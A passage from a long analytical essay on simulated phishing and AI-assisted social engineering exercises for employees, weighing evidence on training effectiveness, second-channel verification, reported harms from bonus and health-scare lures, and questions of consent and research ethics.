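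The argument is weakest in its premise that practice builds resistance. The field trials of ordinary phishing exercises found gains of less than three percentage points, and at the university that Hydari's team studied, people who had just clicked did worst against an email using the same tactics. Practice with feedback alone didn't help people recognise pictures either. A defender of realism could reply that ordinary exercises fail because they are unrealistic. The matched lessons on GPT-5 faces give this some support, since practice on the right material worked much better than practice on a mixture. But those lessons told people what to look for, and the participants did the exercises because they were being paid to take part in a study. At San Diego, most people closed the lesson within seconds, and a more convincing trick would not obviously make them read it.

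Simulations are hard to match to real attacks because employers don't know what software criminals will use. The matched lessons worked because the researchers knew which generator the test would use. A vendor's cloned voice may be excellent and still have different flaws from the attacker's, so staff might learn to recognise only the vendor's clones. Practice can still teach people about attackers' stories and tactics, which change more slowly, but that doesn't require a perfect voice.

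In the phone experiment, a written instruction with a few examples was associated with a fall in disclosure from 77% to 38%. Anyone buying realistic simulated calls should ask how they compare with this simpler method, since any added benefit should be possible to show.

None of the studies described here gave one group of employees AI-made simulated attacks, left a second group without them, and then compared how the two groups handled a later attack. The experiment at the large public university comes closest in its setting, because real staff got AI-written emails at work, and those who entered data had to take training within two weeks. But Bethany and colleagues compared the emails and didn't test whether staff resisted better afterwards. Support for the claim that AI-made exercises make staff safer therefore comes only from ordinary phishing exercises, where the gains are small, and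 from picture quizzes, which are a different task.

A proper trial wouldn't have to be enormous if the benefit were as large as buyers might hope. Suppose 30% of untrained staff would comply with a fake payment request and a year of AI-made exercises cut this to 20%. About 290 people in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A vendor with a few large customers could run that trial within a year. It should include a group that gets only a clear rule and an announced rehearsal, because otherwise it could show that the exercises work better than nothing without showing whether the deception helped.

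Realistic simulations are easier to justify when the aim is to measure how vulnerable staff are, and an occasional test of a random sample is enough for that. An employer that tests staff only with clumsy emails will underestimate how many would fall for a convincing one, and the supervisor's request at the university shows by how much.

### When nothing is left to spot

Taken to its limit, the argument for realism leads to an odd result, an exercise with no warning signs for employees to learn from. Suppose a caller has exactly the manager's voice, the manager's number appears on the display, and the caller knows the project, the client and the name of the manager's dog. Even an attentive employee could not notice anything wrong with the call. If an exercise reproduced it perfectly, the page shown afterwards to an employee who fell for it could not list any signs she had missed.

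Training people to recognise fakes works only if the fakes have flaws, and more realistic exercises have fewer of them. If a vendor's clone is as undetectable as advertised, an exercise that uses it cannot teach anyone to detect clones.

People could still conclude from it that they can't trust any call, which is accurate but useless, since they have to take calls. Or they might learn to make the usual check even when they recognise the voice. This is the right lesson, but it doesn't depend on a realistic fake. The employee should make the same check whether the caller is a clone, a human impressionist or the actual manager, because she can't tell which it is.

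Defenders of realism could reasonably reply that everybody knows the rule, and people break it because they don't believe they could be fooled. Hearing a perfect clone of their own boss would shock them in a way no policy document can. Listeners in the vishing experiment were often confident when they were wrong, which is some evidence of misplaced confidence. But a security team could produce that shock without tricking anyone, by playing a cloned voice to staff, with its owner's agreement, and asking them to tell it from a real recording. Whether that would work as well as being fooled for real is unknown.

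The other good use for a realistic caller is rehearsal. Saying "I'll call you back" to an impatient superior is awkward, and people might find it easier with practice. The call would need to put pressure on the employee but not fool them, so they could know from the start that the voice was cloned. None of the experiments tested this kind of practice, which seems to me the most promising thing to test.

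### Checking through a second channel

Second-channel verification lets employees check a request without relying on how convincing the caller is. An employee who is asked for a payment, a change of bank details or a new password calls the person the caller claims to be, using the number in the staff directory, and reports the request if that person knows nothing about it.

The strength of the method is that the quality of the fake drops out. Suppose that a fake is so good that every employee believes it. Let *c* be the share of employees who check anyway, and *a* the chance that the attacker also controls the channel they check through. The fraud then succeeds with probability

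(1 − *c*) + *c* × *a*

If 90% of employees check through a second channel and the attacker controls that channel 2% of the time, the fraud succeeds in 11.8% of cases. Raising the share who check to 99% cuts this to about 3%. If the employer instead kept checking at 90% and taught 13% of staff to see through the fake, a gain like the best one in the picture experiment, the fraud would still succeed in about 10.3% of cases. Spotting fakes helps, but an employer with limited time for training should spend most of it on teaching staff to check.

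The rule also takes much less effort than suspicion. If callers ask for money or a password in ten of an employee's thousand calls, she makes ten return calls instead of doubting 200 people because of how they sound.

#### Where the check can fail

The second channel used to verify a request has to be one the attacker doesn't control. Email is a poor choice because in lateral phishing the message comes from the colleague's real account, so an employee who replies to ask whether the request is genuine is asking the attacker. Chat has the same problem if it uses the same compromised account. Calling the number in the directory is better, unless the attacker has changed the directory.

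Employees can also easily mistake postponing a request for checking it. In the phone experiment, 48 of the 116 participants who kept the secret did so by putting the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking the caller to email the company's general address. Figueiredo and colleagues report that this prompted the software to hang up. A more persistent attacker would have sent the email, and a colleague opening it might have assumed that the secretary had already dealt with the caller. To check the request, the employee has to be the one who contacts the person the caller claims to be.

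Other employees don't check because the request seems routine or because they fear irritating a superior. Fixed channels for sensitive requests can help. In the survey of tailored emails, 58 of the 62 comments about the communication channel gave it as a reason for distrust. People said that such a request would normally reach them by phone or on Teams, or that they'd go to Teams themselves instead of following a link. Francia and colleagues suggest that a language model can insert plausible details without knowing which channel a particular workplace uses. If everyone in a company knows that changes to bank details arrive only through the finance system, they can tell that a phone request is wrong even if the voice is flawless.

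Attackers can learn a company's habits too, for instance from a hacked account, so the rule should hold even when the request comes by the expected route, at least for large payments. It also has to apply to senior executives. If the chief executive sometimes phones the accounts department with an urgent transfer and expects it within the hour, staff will learn from these real calls not to check, and simulations can't undo that.

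## Harm to employees and to trust at work

Ordinary simulated phishing prevents few clicks, and no trial has shown that AI-made simulations do better. An employer might still run exercises if they did no harm. But since 2020 at least six have upset staff badly enough to make the news, and the complaints about them mix several kinds of harm:

- **False hope or fear** comes from the lure itself. It affects everyone who believes the message, including people who never click.
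- **Shame** comes from learning that one has failed, especially if other people know.
- **Punishment** is whatever the employer adds afterwards, from a compulsory course to dismissal.
- **Lost time** includes the minutes that staff spend on fake messages and the hours that help desks spend on their questions.
- **Distrust** lasts longer than the exercise. Employees may stop believing genuine messages from their employer, or stop telling the security team about mistakes.

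These harms need different remedies. A gentler lure avoids false hope, but it does not protect an employee whose manager gets a list of the people who failed.

### Promises of money and time off

In September 2020 Tribune Publishing, which owned the Chicago Tribune and other American newspapers, sent its staff a phishing test offering bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. The company had imposed furloughs and pay cuts, and the email said that cutting costs had made the bonuses possible. Employees complained on Twitter that the test was a slap in the face. *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email* (Sjouwerman, 2020) quotes the company's apology, which called the topic "misleading and insensitive". Tribune also said that it had fallen victim to such attacks before and that criminals regularly use this kind of language. Sjouwerman, who ran KnowBe4, whose software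 Tribune used, points out that Tribune had created the test itself.

Three months later the internet company GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test that offered a $650 Christmas bonus and asked them to fill in a form with their personal details. About 500 clicked. Two days later the security chief wrote to tell them they had failed, according to an AFP report carried by Gadgets 360. GoDaddy apologised and said it needed to be more sensitive, but added that the test had mimicked real attacks.

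In April 2021, as a security test, the British rail operator West Midlands Trains sent 2,500 employees an email that thanked them for their work during the pandemic and suggested that a link led to a reward and a message from the managing director. Webber (2021), in *Rail staff falsely promised bonus in cyber security exercise*, reports that one worker at the company had died of Covid-19 and many others had fallen ill. The rail union TSSA called the test "totally crass and reprehensible" and demanded an apology and a real bonus for everyone. The company's statement offered neither, and said that the test had used the language of real criminals "but without the damaging consequences".

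A year later, a phishing test at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) offered up to $7,500 to employees in financial hardship because of the pandemic. A nurse quoted in Ehrlich's *OHSU falsely promises $7,500 to workers in phishing exercise* (2022) called the email tone-deaf after two years of extra work and loss. According to Willamette Week's *Fake phishing email sent by OHSU to employees to gauge employee gullibility* (2022), the university signed the email with the name of a real union member, and the union said this could have exposed that person to angry messages. OHSU deleted the email from inboxes and apologised. It said it had copied a real scam, and conceded that its attempt to educate staff had felt just as exploitive as the scam.

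The most recent case is from Canada, where Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services launched CorCare, a new health records system, in April 2026. In the months before the launch, staff had worked mandatory overtime and had leave requests refused. On 16 June the health service emailed staff to thank them and promised everyone an extra paid day off, the "June Holiday", if they registered through a link. CP24's *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* (2026) quotes a worker who clicked, teared up at finally being recognised, and was "left feeling foolish".

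NL Health Services (2026) apologised the next day and said its approach had not been appropriate. The nurses' union, RNU (2026), said it objected only to this lure, not to cybersecurity education. NAPE (2026), which represents other public employees, wanted the people responsible removed from their positions. NAPE's president also told CP24 that at least one specialist had decided to leave, but this is a union's account and doesn't show how many people left. The health authority promised to finish an investigation within two weeks. More than two months later, it still wasn't ready to share the details and said the exercise had "good intentions" (VOCM).

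The offers ranged from a day off to $10,000, and the smallest caused as much anger as the largest. In each case, staff felt they had earned the reward, and the employer had reason to know it. Rating how hard a lure is to spot doesn't prevent this. The NIST Phish Scale gives higher scores to lures that are relevant to people's jobs and fit current events, so a promise of leave just after a gruelling software launch would rate as a good test.

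These cases are not typical. KnowBe4 alone was sending more than 10 million simulated phishing emails a month in 2020, and only a handful of exercises have caused a scandal, though smaller upsets probably go unreported. In ITPro's *They risk damaging confidence*, a security consultant describes a UK police force that ran what sounds like an ordinary test a week after announcing a restructuring with likely redundancies. Officers who clicked saw "whoops, you've failed this training" and were angry, even though nobody had promised them anything.

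### A false alarm about Ebola

On Sunday 18 August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent its employees a phishing test claiming that a colleague had caught Ebola after visiting South Africa. Alicia Riley, a sociologist at the university who researches infectious disease, believed it at first. According to Lookout, a local news site, she asked colleagues whether they had received the email, messaged a friend who had worked in Liberia during its Ebola outbreak, and wrote to the IT department. A few hours later, the department replied with the "good news" that she had identified a simulated phishing email.

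Riley did everything people are taught to do in security training, but she was still frightened and lost part of her Sunday. The results of an exercise don't show this kind of harm, because the log records a response like hers as a success.

The campus health centre had to publish a correction the same day, headed *Phishing email with misleading health information* (UCSC, 2024). On Monday the university's chief information security officer apologised for causing unnecessary panic, spreading harmful information about South Africa, and "potentially undermining trust in public health messaging". Nobody seems to have measured whether trust fell, but the worry is reasonable because news of a real outbreak would reach staff through much the same kind of email.

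### Shame, stress and the people who like the exercises

Most exercises use duller lures, such as a password that is about to expire. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, studied how people react to such lures at a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees. In January 2023 the company sent each employee one of three fake emails, two that seemed to come from the company and one that seemed to come from Microsoft. In all, 4,520 people clicked and 3,034 reported the email. The researchers invited both groups to answer a short questionnaire on the spot, and 309 clickers and 99 reporters did.

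On a scale from 1 to 10, clickers rated their stress at that moment at 5.4 and reporters at 3.4. Schöps and colleagues conclude that the exercise raised clickers' stress. The rise looks small, because clickers rated their stress on an average working day at 5.5. Reporters were well below their usual 4.8, perhaps because they were pleased with themselves. When asked directly, clickers said they felt only slightly more stressed than before the email.

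A few people took it much harder. One wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company" and had to calm down before becoming ill. Such reactions don't show up in an average, and an employer can't tell in advance who will react this way.

Clickers were also less confident that they could recognise phishing (3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for reporters). Failing may have reduced their confidence, or less confident people may have been more likely to click. Some loss of confidence might be useful, since people in several studies in the last section were too sure of their judgement. But people who decide they can't tell real from fake may give up trying.

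Of the 268 staff who gave usable answers to the open questions, 84% called the exercise effective and about 7% said it wasn't. All 21 employees the researchers interviewed viewed it positively, and more than half wanted fake emails more often. Most of the Swiss employees Lain and colleagues interviewed also thought well of such exercises.

This is evidence against the view that simulated phishing routinely humiliates staff. Its main weakness is that only 5.4% of the people who clicked or reported filled in the questionnaire. People who had just fallen for a fake page may not have wanted to follow another link on it, and the angriest may have closed it. Staff may also hesitate to criticise their employer. Many respondents approved because they thought the exercise worked, but the field trials mostly contradict that belief.

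Some employers shame people on purpose. Ryan Wright, a professor at the University of Virginia, told SHRM about an organisation that gives a rubber chicken to people who fail a simulation. He would rather give a free coffee to people who report one. Chocolates made no visible difference in the Swiss trial, but a free coffee does not harm employees.

### Feeling betrayed by the security team

Wright also co-wrote the main study of betrayal, *An Empirical Investigation of The Unintended Consequences of Vulnerability Assessments* (Pienta, Thatcher and colleagues, 2024). It examined how employees react when a security team looks for weak points among them, for instance by sending fake phishing emails or scanning their mail. Staff may see these tactics as a threat, because being singled out as a security risk can damage their standing at work. In the study, employees who saw the tactics as harmful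 often felt betrayed by the security team and were more inclined to avoid, abandon or sabotage security rules and tools.

In 2021 Wright told SHRM that the evidence came from "a large-scale field experiment", but the 2024 paper describes a survey about imagined situations, follow-up interviews, and a further survey of employees and an outside panel. These methods are good at showing how people feel about being tested but less good at showing that the tests cause sabotage. People may not act as they say they would, and someone who already resents the company might report both feeling betrayed and breaking its rules.

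Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm warn in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff* that some employees click on every link to protest against being tricked. In a survey experiment reported in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) asked 793 people in the UK how likely they would be to click if they had already recognised their employer's test. The average answer was 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and neither the lure nor the threatened punishment made a significant difference. Only 11 people mentioned protest as a reason. So deliberate clicking seems to be rare, though people might be less restrained after an exercise like Newfoundland's than in a survey.

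If the explanation based on standing at work is right, and people feel betrayed mainly because the exercise identifies them as a risk, an employer can avoid much of the problem by recording no names. It would still be responsible for the lure, since the staff in Newfoundland objected to the false promise regardless of who saw the results.

### Disciplining people who fail

Employers punish more often than they reward in phishing exercises, according to research that Lain and colleagues cite. Punishment can work, at least briefly. In the manufacturing experiment described earlier, employees the company punished fell for the next fake email much less often than those who had made the same mistake but were not punished.

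But punishment gives people a reason to hide real mistakes. If an employee reports at once that she typed her password into a strange page, the security team can change it before anyone uses it. If she waits because she is afraid, the attacker has more time. Volkamer and colleagues expect punishment to reduce reporting for this reason, and argue that it is also indefensible because staff can't always tell simulated attacks from real ones. They add that an employer who promises no consequences for failing a test has to make the same promise about real attacks. I think this is right, since an employee deciding whether to report an email she fell for can't know whether it was a test. The field experiment measured whether employees fell for a second fake email, not whether punished employees would report falling for a real one.

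Discipline also falls partly on people who were just unlucky. Suppose an employer tests everyone monthly and disciplines anyone who fails three times in a year. If it has 1,000 equally careful employees, each with a 10% chance of clicking on any given test, about 110 of them will fail at least three times by chance alone. Some people are more prone to click than others. At the San Diego hospital, 3.5% of employees clicked four or more times in eight rounds, compared with the roughly 1% expected if everyone had had the same 12% chance of clicking in each round. But those people may have received more genuine emails that looked like the fake ones, or had more work to get through, so the number of failures alone doesn't show that they were careless.

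Staff and the public seem to object to punishment more than to tempting lures. Schwab and colleagues asked each participant to read one version of a planned exercise and rate how acceptable it was from 1 to 10. A lure that promised a pay rise lowered the rating by about 0.5 points. For those who clicked, an interview with the employer lowered it by 1.6 and dismissal by 3.4, while compulsory training made no significant difference. The pay-rise lure may have a larger effect at a company that has just cut pay, which the imaginary company had not.

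Some employers rule out punishment. The University of Oregon, which is separate from OHSU, tells staff that its simulated phishing emails have no negative consequences and that it collects no personal data from them. An employer that runs simulations to teach gives up little by making this promise. If some people do click repeatedly, the employer can give them stronger sign-in protection without treating it as a penalty.

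### Lost time

Choosing a supplier for these exercises can cost far more than sending the emails, which costs almost nothing. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees while it chose a supplier, which took over a year. One of the researchers worked in its security department for five months and recorded who did what. The team estimated that the choice took 1,794.5 working hours and cost about €54,000 in wages, not including the price of the product or the work of running it.

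That is less than €2 per employee, so the cost of preparation alone is a weak argument against exercises at a company of this size. A small company would have fewer employees to spread the cost over, but would probably also need fewer meetings. The emails themselves take up more staff time than the preparation. If each monthly email took every employee just one minute to read and deal with, 30,000 people would spend 6,000 hours a year on them, more than three times as long as choosing the supplier took.

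The company had already abandoned one programme during its first test because employees' questions overwhelmed the service desk. Volkamer and colleagues say they have seen this at several organisations. Real attacks keep arriving during an exercise, while the people who should deal with them are busy answering questions about fake ones.

Following the training exactly would take far more time. Volkamer and colleagues mention a campaign at a UK bank that told staff to take five minutes before acting on a message. An employee who gets 50 emails a day would need over four hours a day to do this. Nobody does, so staff learn to ignore security advice.

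### Distrust of genuine messages

Staff who learn to suspect fake messages will also suspect some real ones. Volkamer and colleagues describe organisations where outside companies, such as travel agencies and survey firms, struggle to get replies. They warn that invoices may go unpaid and job applications unread. Their paper analyses the practice without an experiment and doesn't estimate how often these problems occur. The closest measurement comes from the large bank described earlier, where training and simulations seem to have increased the reporting of harmless mail.

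The harm depends on what employees come to distrust. An employee who stops trusting emails about pay, and looks for news of a bonus on the company's website instead, has learned something useful. If she stops trusting the people who run the company, she may ignore the website too. After the June Holiday email, NAPE's members phoned their union to ask whether the message was genuine. Checking through a separate channel was sensible, but they asked their union rather than their employer.

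Exercises can also make real attacks harder to stop. Someone who clicks on a genuine phishing email may assume it was another test and that the security team already knows. In the study by Schöps and colleagues, eight of the 21 interviewees thought staff shouldn't discuss the fake emails during the exercise, because doing so would make it less effective. Volkamer and colleagues describe help desks that thank people for their report and ask them not to tell anyone else. Exercises that depend on silence train people not to warn their colleagues, which employers want them to do as fast as possible in a real attack.

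### "Criminals use the same lures"

Nearly every employer in these cases defended itself by saying, correctly, that real attackers use the same tricks. Stony Brook University in New York warned its staff about a scam in April 2022 that offered up to $4,000 to people affected by "community hardship caused by the COVID-19 pandemic", the same phrase that OHSU used (Stony Brook University). Stanford's *Phishing Alert* describes a scam similar to the Ebola email in Santa Cruz, in which faculty members were told that a co-worker had been exposed to mpox. Such lures also work. *Got Phished* (Goel, Williams and Dincelli, 2017) reports an experiment in which people were more vulnerable to phishing when they feared losing or hoped to gain something valuable.

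Employers have good reason to prepare staff for these lures, but that doesn't mean they should send them. The real scam had reached OHSU staff in late March. OHSU could have shown everyone that email, marked the clues that it was a scam, and explained how the university announces genuine financial help. Instead it sent a general warning about online scams and then, in April, a test email that copied the scam's wording and came from an address ending in "ohsu.edu", according to SecureWorld, a security news site.

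The best case for OHSU's test is that it could show whether people still fell for a known scam within weeks of a warning. But a random sample would have been enough to find that out, and OHSU didn't need to put a colleague's name on the email or offer money to people in hardship. At San Diego, emails about the dress code and the vacation policy drew clicks from around 30% of untrained staff, so an employer can set a hard test with a dull subject.

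Exposure to tempting lures doesn't seem to teach much either. In the San Diego trial, training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email. Employers who say staff must practise on the most tempting messages are relying on a benefit that the best trial didn't find.

A false promise of a bonus is also morally different when it comes from the employer rather than a criminal. The employee may be glad that the security team warned her about a criminal's lie. When the employer sends the lure, the people who decide her pay have lied to her about it. They know what she has been through and will need her to believe them in future. Criminals' use of a lure shows that it is realistic, but the employer still has to show that the realism is worth the harm. Criminals also phone parents in the cloned voice of a frightened child, and no decent employer would test its staff that way.

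Some in the industry accept part of this. Sjouwerman wrote after the Tribune affair that exercises have to be sensitive to a company's circumstances, and he recommended trying a doubtful email on a small group first. Testing the June Holiday email on a dozen nurses would probably have stopped it. KnowBe4 also files some of its templates under "controversial". A security expert quoted by ITPro advises caution with any lure about pay, bonuses, leave or personal hardship, because it can damage trust in genuine internal messages.

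### What AI could add

None of the reports on the six exercises says that the employer used AI, so any effect of AI on these harms has to be inferred from what the tools can do. Some other exercises do use cloned voices. CloneX's *Cyberattack Simulations*, a vendor's page, offers to call an unsuspecting employee in the voice of someone trusted, such as a manager, with permission. TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack* describes an authorised test at a large business in which a cloned voice tricked an experienced employee.

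A cloned voice would probably make the harm more personal. OHSU staff could blame "the administration", but an employee fooled by her manager's voice can direct her anger at the manager, whom she has to work with the next morning. The manager may have agreed to the cloning without thinking about this. The OHSU email raised a smaller version of the problem by using a union member's name.

Employees are also likely to feel more ashamed after falling for a simulated call than after clicking on a link. A click takes a second, and people can tell themselves that they weren't paying attention. Somebody who spent five minutes helping a machine has more to be embarrassed about, especially if there is a recording. The caller could spare employees some of the embarrassment by stopping as soon as they agree to the request and explaining that it was a test.

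False hope could become harder to prevent if a language model writes a different message for each of 10,000 employees, because the personnel department couldn't review every one. Newfoundland's test used only one email, and the interim chief executive said that the necessary people hadn't reviewed it. A model told to write whatever a given employee is most likely to click on might well offer a pay advance to somebody in debt, or news about a transfer to somebody who has asked for one. Employers could forbid such subjects and have software check every draft for them. That would catch an offer of a bonus or a day off, but it might not catch an ordinary message that hurts one person because of something that happened to them last week.

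## Consent and the argument for deceiving one's own staff

The nurses' union in Newfoundland objected to one false promise, not to security training. Employers may have reason to keep the date of a test secret, since a test is useless if staff know it is coming, but they need a further reason to tell staff something untrue.

### Deceiving people and not telling them

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) defines deception broadly as intentionally giving other people a false belief, maintaining one they already hold, or stopping them from learning something true.

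The word "deception" is clearer if kept for causing a false belief, as a simulated phishing email does when it makes people believe that a parcel is waiting or that the leave rules have changed. A manager who checks desks for confidential papers without warning might count as a deceiver in a broader sense, because he keeps the date from his staff. But he tells them nothing untrue, and staff who know that inspections happen don't expect to know when, so it is clearer to call the inspection unannounced.

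Two of the rules that Ruohonen and colleagues take from earlier work on persuasive technology distinguish withholding information from misinforming people. One asks designers to disclose their motives and methods, unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The other forbids them, without exception, to misinform people in order to persuade them. Keeping the date of a test secret can satisfy the first rule, but the fake parcel breaks the second.

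Defenders of simulated phishing could compare it to poker, where players accept bluffing when they sit down to play. A standing notice that the company sends test emails might secure similar consent from staff. However, poker players know when they are playing and can leave the table, while employees have to keep reading their mail and find the tests mixed in with genuine messages they must act on. The comparison works better for a test email that poses as an unknown courier than for one that poses as the personnel department, because staff need to be able to trust what that department tells them.

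Staff can also stay deceived after the exercise ends. San Diego's hospital didn't debrief its staff, so an employee who read the fake email about the dress code and didn't click could have gone on believing that the code had changed.

### What staff can agree to

Ruohonen and colleagues describe informed consent as requiring full disclosure, the ability to understand it, freedom to withdraw at any time, and voluntary agreement. It justifies more than any other form of consent. An employee who has agreed to receive a call in a cloned voice within the next six months, and knows what the employer will record, has little reason to complain when it comes.

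Telling people they are being tested may change how they behave, but perhaps not for long. In *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, the writer accepts that people would probably act differently if they knew they were being studied for the next hour, but asks whether this would last a year. None of the trials described so far compared staff who had agreed to a test with staff who hadn't.

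Employees may find it hard to refuse a security test because they depend on the employer for pay and references, and refusing may make them look as though they have something to hide. An employer can reduce this pressure by letting staff refuse through an outside body, keeping refusals from managers, and offering an announced drill instead. But refusals distort the results. If a fifth of the staff opt out and would have clicked 20% of the time, while the others click 10% of the time, the test will show 10% when the rate for the whole staff is 12%.

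Standing notice avoids this distortion because it doesn't ask anyone to agree. For the same reason, an employee who keeps working shows only that they received the notice. Still, it lets people ask questions and object before any test. It covers only what a reader would expect from its wording. "We occasionally send simulated phishing emails" prepares staff for a fake parcel delivery email but not for a recorded phone call in their manager's voice, so an employer that adds a new kind of test owes staff a new notice.

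Unions and works councils, which employees elect to represent them to the employer, can agree on behalf of everyone. This solves part of the refusal problem, because a union can say no without exposing any one member. It can also bargain over the terms, such as a ban on lures about pay or illness, a rule that managers never see names, or a date for deleting recordings. But many workplaces have neither body, and representatives who approve the lures in advance have to keep them secret from their own members. A majority may also accept exercises that badly upset a few people, so a good agreement would still let individuals opt out.

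A committee that the employer appoints is a weaker substitute. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, a "trusted agents committee" of more than eight people reviews and approves the fake emails before each campaign. Its members come from areas such as human resources, legal affairs, student affairs and research integrity. A committee like this might well have stopped the June Holiday email. But Bethany and colleagues mention no union or elected staff representative on it, so it checks the employer's judgement without giving employees a say.

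Finally, employers can ask for approval after a debriefing. In their 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues had the company email all participants an explanation at the end and gave them 60 days to withdraw. Only 14 of 4,554 did. Such approval can permit researchers to keep using someone's data, but the deception has already happened. The small number is also hard to interpret because the researchers treated silence as approval, and employees who rush through their inboxes may not have read the debriefing. Withdrawing from the study is also different from refusing the company's regular tests.

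Asking staff afterwards whether they would have agreed to a test is more useful for planning the next one. If half say no, the employer shouldn't run a similar test again.

### The case for deception in five premises

The argument for deceptive exercises goes as follows:

1. Real attacks do serious harm.
2. Exercises that deceive staff reduce this harm.
3. No milder method reduces it as much.
4. The harm to staff is small.
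5. Staff have accepted the practice, or reasonably would.

Employers usually argue hardest for the first premise, which is the easiest to defend. Ho and colleagues cite US government figures for 2023 that list more than 725 large breaches of health data, covering over 133 million records. Many of these breaches will not have begun with phishing, but the university in Bethany's study estimates that dealing with phishing incidents took staff time worth $4.8 million over two years.

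An employee could answer that these are mostly the employer's losses, and that staff shouldn't have to put up with lies to protect somebody else's money. This is a fair point against a company that is only protecting its profits, but it is much weaker in a hospital, where the stolen records are about patients. Criminals also steal from employees directly, for instance by tricking the payroll office into sending their wages to a different account.

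The second premise is weaker. The controlled trials found small gains at best, and none measured real losses. Defenders can point out that small effects add up, since San Diego's gain of 1.7 percentage points would mean about 340 fewer clicks each time the hospital tested all 19,789 employees. But at the trained groups' click rate of about 12%, more than 2,300 people would still click, and an attacker may need only one. No trial shows even a small gain for cloned voices or other AI-made exercises.

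The third premise fails for most exercises that aim to teach. Passkeys and email warnings protect people better than lessons do. Neither stops an employee from paying a fake invoice, but employers can openly teach staff to check payment requests by calling a known number. The premise is much stronger for measurement, which depends on surprise, though it needs only a random sample of staff.

Critics of the fourth premise can accept that the average harm is small and still object that some people suffer far more, such as the employee who felt "worthless" after failing a test. Defenders can reply that employers keep performance reviews even though a few people take them badly. They can add that the worst harm came from choices an employer can avoid, such as promising bonuses or sending managers a list of names. This reply works for dull emails when nobody is punished afterward. It doesn't yet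 work for cloned voices, because nobody has measured how people feel after such a call.

The fifth premise contains two claims, one of which is that staff have accepted the practice. Employers who say this may be relying on a computer-use policy that people signed on their first day, along with a dozen other papers. Anyone who refused to sign would have lost the job, so the signature is weak evidence that they accepted the practice.

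Large majorities in the surveys approved of simulated phishing, which is some evidence that staff *reasonably would* accept the practice. But many approved because they thought it worked. To find out whether staff would still approve if they were better informed, an employer could show a random group the trial results and the kinds of lure it plans to use, then ask whether they would accept being tested.

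Employers could also ask themselves whether they would be willing to publish the policy. A company could tell its staff that it sometimes sends fake parcel notices, but it would not tell them that it sometimes promises bonuses it doesn't intend to pay, because they would object and stop believing in real bonuses.

With these limits, the five premises can support occasionally testing a random sample of staff with ordinary lures, but not sending everyone a trick email each month as training.

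### How research ethics treats fake phishing

University researchers who want to deceive people usually need permission from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US. Salah El-Din's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive! Ethical Questions in Phishing Research* (2012) describes a long dispute between researchers and these committees. Many committees object that deception contradicts informed consent, takes away people's control over the risks they run, and may distress them. Committees also fear that participants will sue the university.

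Researchers answer that deception isn't wrong in itself and that a committee should look at the reasons for it. Some cite findings that participants in psychology experiments enjoyed deceptive studies more than honest ones and felt they had learned more. This is weak support for deceiving employees, because volunteers for an experiment have chosen to take part in something unusual.

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles behind the US rules, allows researchers to withhold some information. In the passage that Salah El-Din cites, it warns them to separate cases in which disclosure would destroy the research from cases in which it would only inconvenience the researcher. Many workplace exercises would fall into the second group, because an employer that wants to teach people loses little by telling them what it is doing.

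Under the US federal rules, a board can waive consent if the study meets these conditions:

- It involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses information that identifies people, the researchers could not practicably do it without that information.
- The waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
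- Where appropriate, the researchers tell participants the relevant facts afterwards.

#### Whether to tell people afterwards

The last condition applies only "where appropriate", and Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson of Indiana University relied on that wording in a 2007 paper on designing phishing experiments. They argued that if people don't know they are in an experiment, telling them afterwards might be what harms them, and that "the right to know the truth is not a recognized absolute right". Indiana's review board had already approved an experiment with fake eBay messages on this reasoning, and the researchers did not debrief the participants.

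In a post, CAIDA quotes the 2007 paper at length and calls its position questionable. It argues that if people would be upset to learn that researchers deceived them, this counts against the deception, and hiding it doesn't remove the objection. CAIDA also asks what would be wrong with a study that obtained consent and therefore underestimated how many people fall for phishing, since even a low estimate could persuade governments and website designers to act.

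Finn and Jakobsson's argument is most plausible for a single experiment on strangers, who may never find out about it and will never deal with the researchers again. It is much less plausible at work, where many people will find out anyway because colleagues compare notes, and where the employer needs them to trust its next message. Writing to everyone after a test also seems to teach staff the most, so an employer that stays silent loses most of the benefit.

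#### Why company exercises escape review

The US rules cover research, defined as systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. A company that tests its own staff usually isn't trying to produce general knowledge. CAIDA notes that companies don't need a review board's approval for internal projects. The same fake email may therefore need approval if a professor sends it for a study, but not if the security department sends it as an exercise.

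The large field trials combined the two, since companies sent the emails and academics analysed the results. They handled consent in quite different ways.

| Trial | What staff knew beforehand | Ethics review | What staff learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 2019–2020 | The company might send test emails | No formal request, because the data were anonymous | Nothing, unless they fell for an email and were in the training group |
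| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | The company might send test emails | Board approved the study and waived consent | Everyone got an explanation and could withdraw |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Tests took place, but not when | Board found that it was not human-subjects research | Nothing, unless they clicked and were in a training group |
| Bethany and colleagues | Tests were a regular practice | Board found that it fell outside the rules | Those who entered data saw a warning page |

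The company's security chief initiated and approved the 2019–2020 trial. Lain and colleagues received only anonymous data, and their university doesn't require a review for analysing such data. But they had also advised the company on the design, including how to divide the employees into 12 groups and which warnings to show. So they helped plan the deception, although the rule they relied on covers only the analysis.

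Lain and colleagues argue that participants faced only minimal risk because they regularly receive real phishing emails anyway. This is reasonable as to the number of emails, since one more scam among dozens changes little. But as a general argument, it would allow a company in a city full of pickpockets to pick its employees' pockets. Deception by an employer also puts the employee's relationship with that employer at risk, which ordinary phishing by criminals does not. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments can waste time and create distrust, but say they felt the scientific value was worth it.

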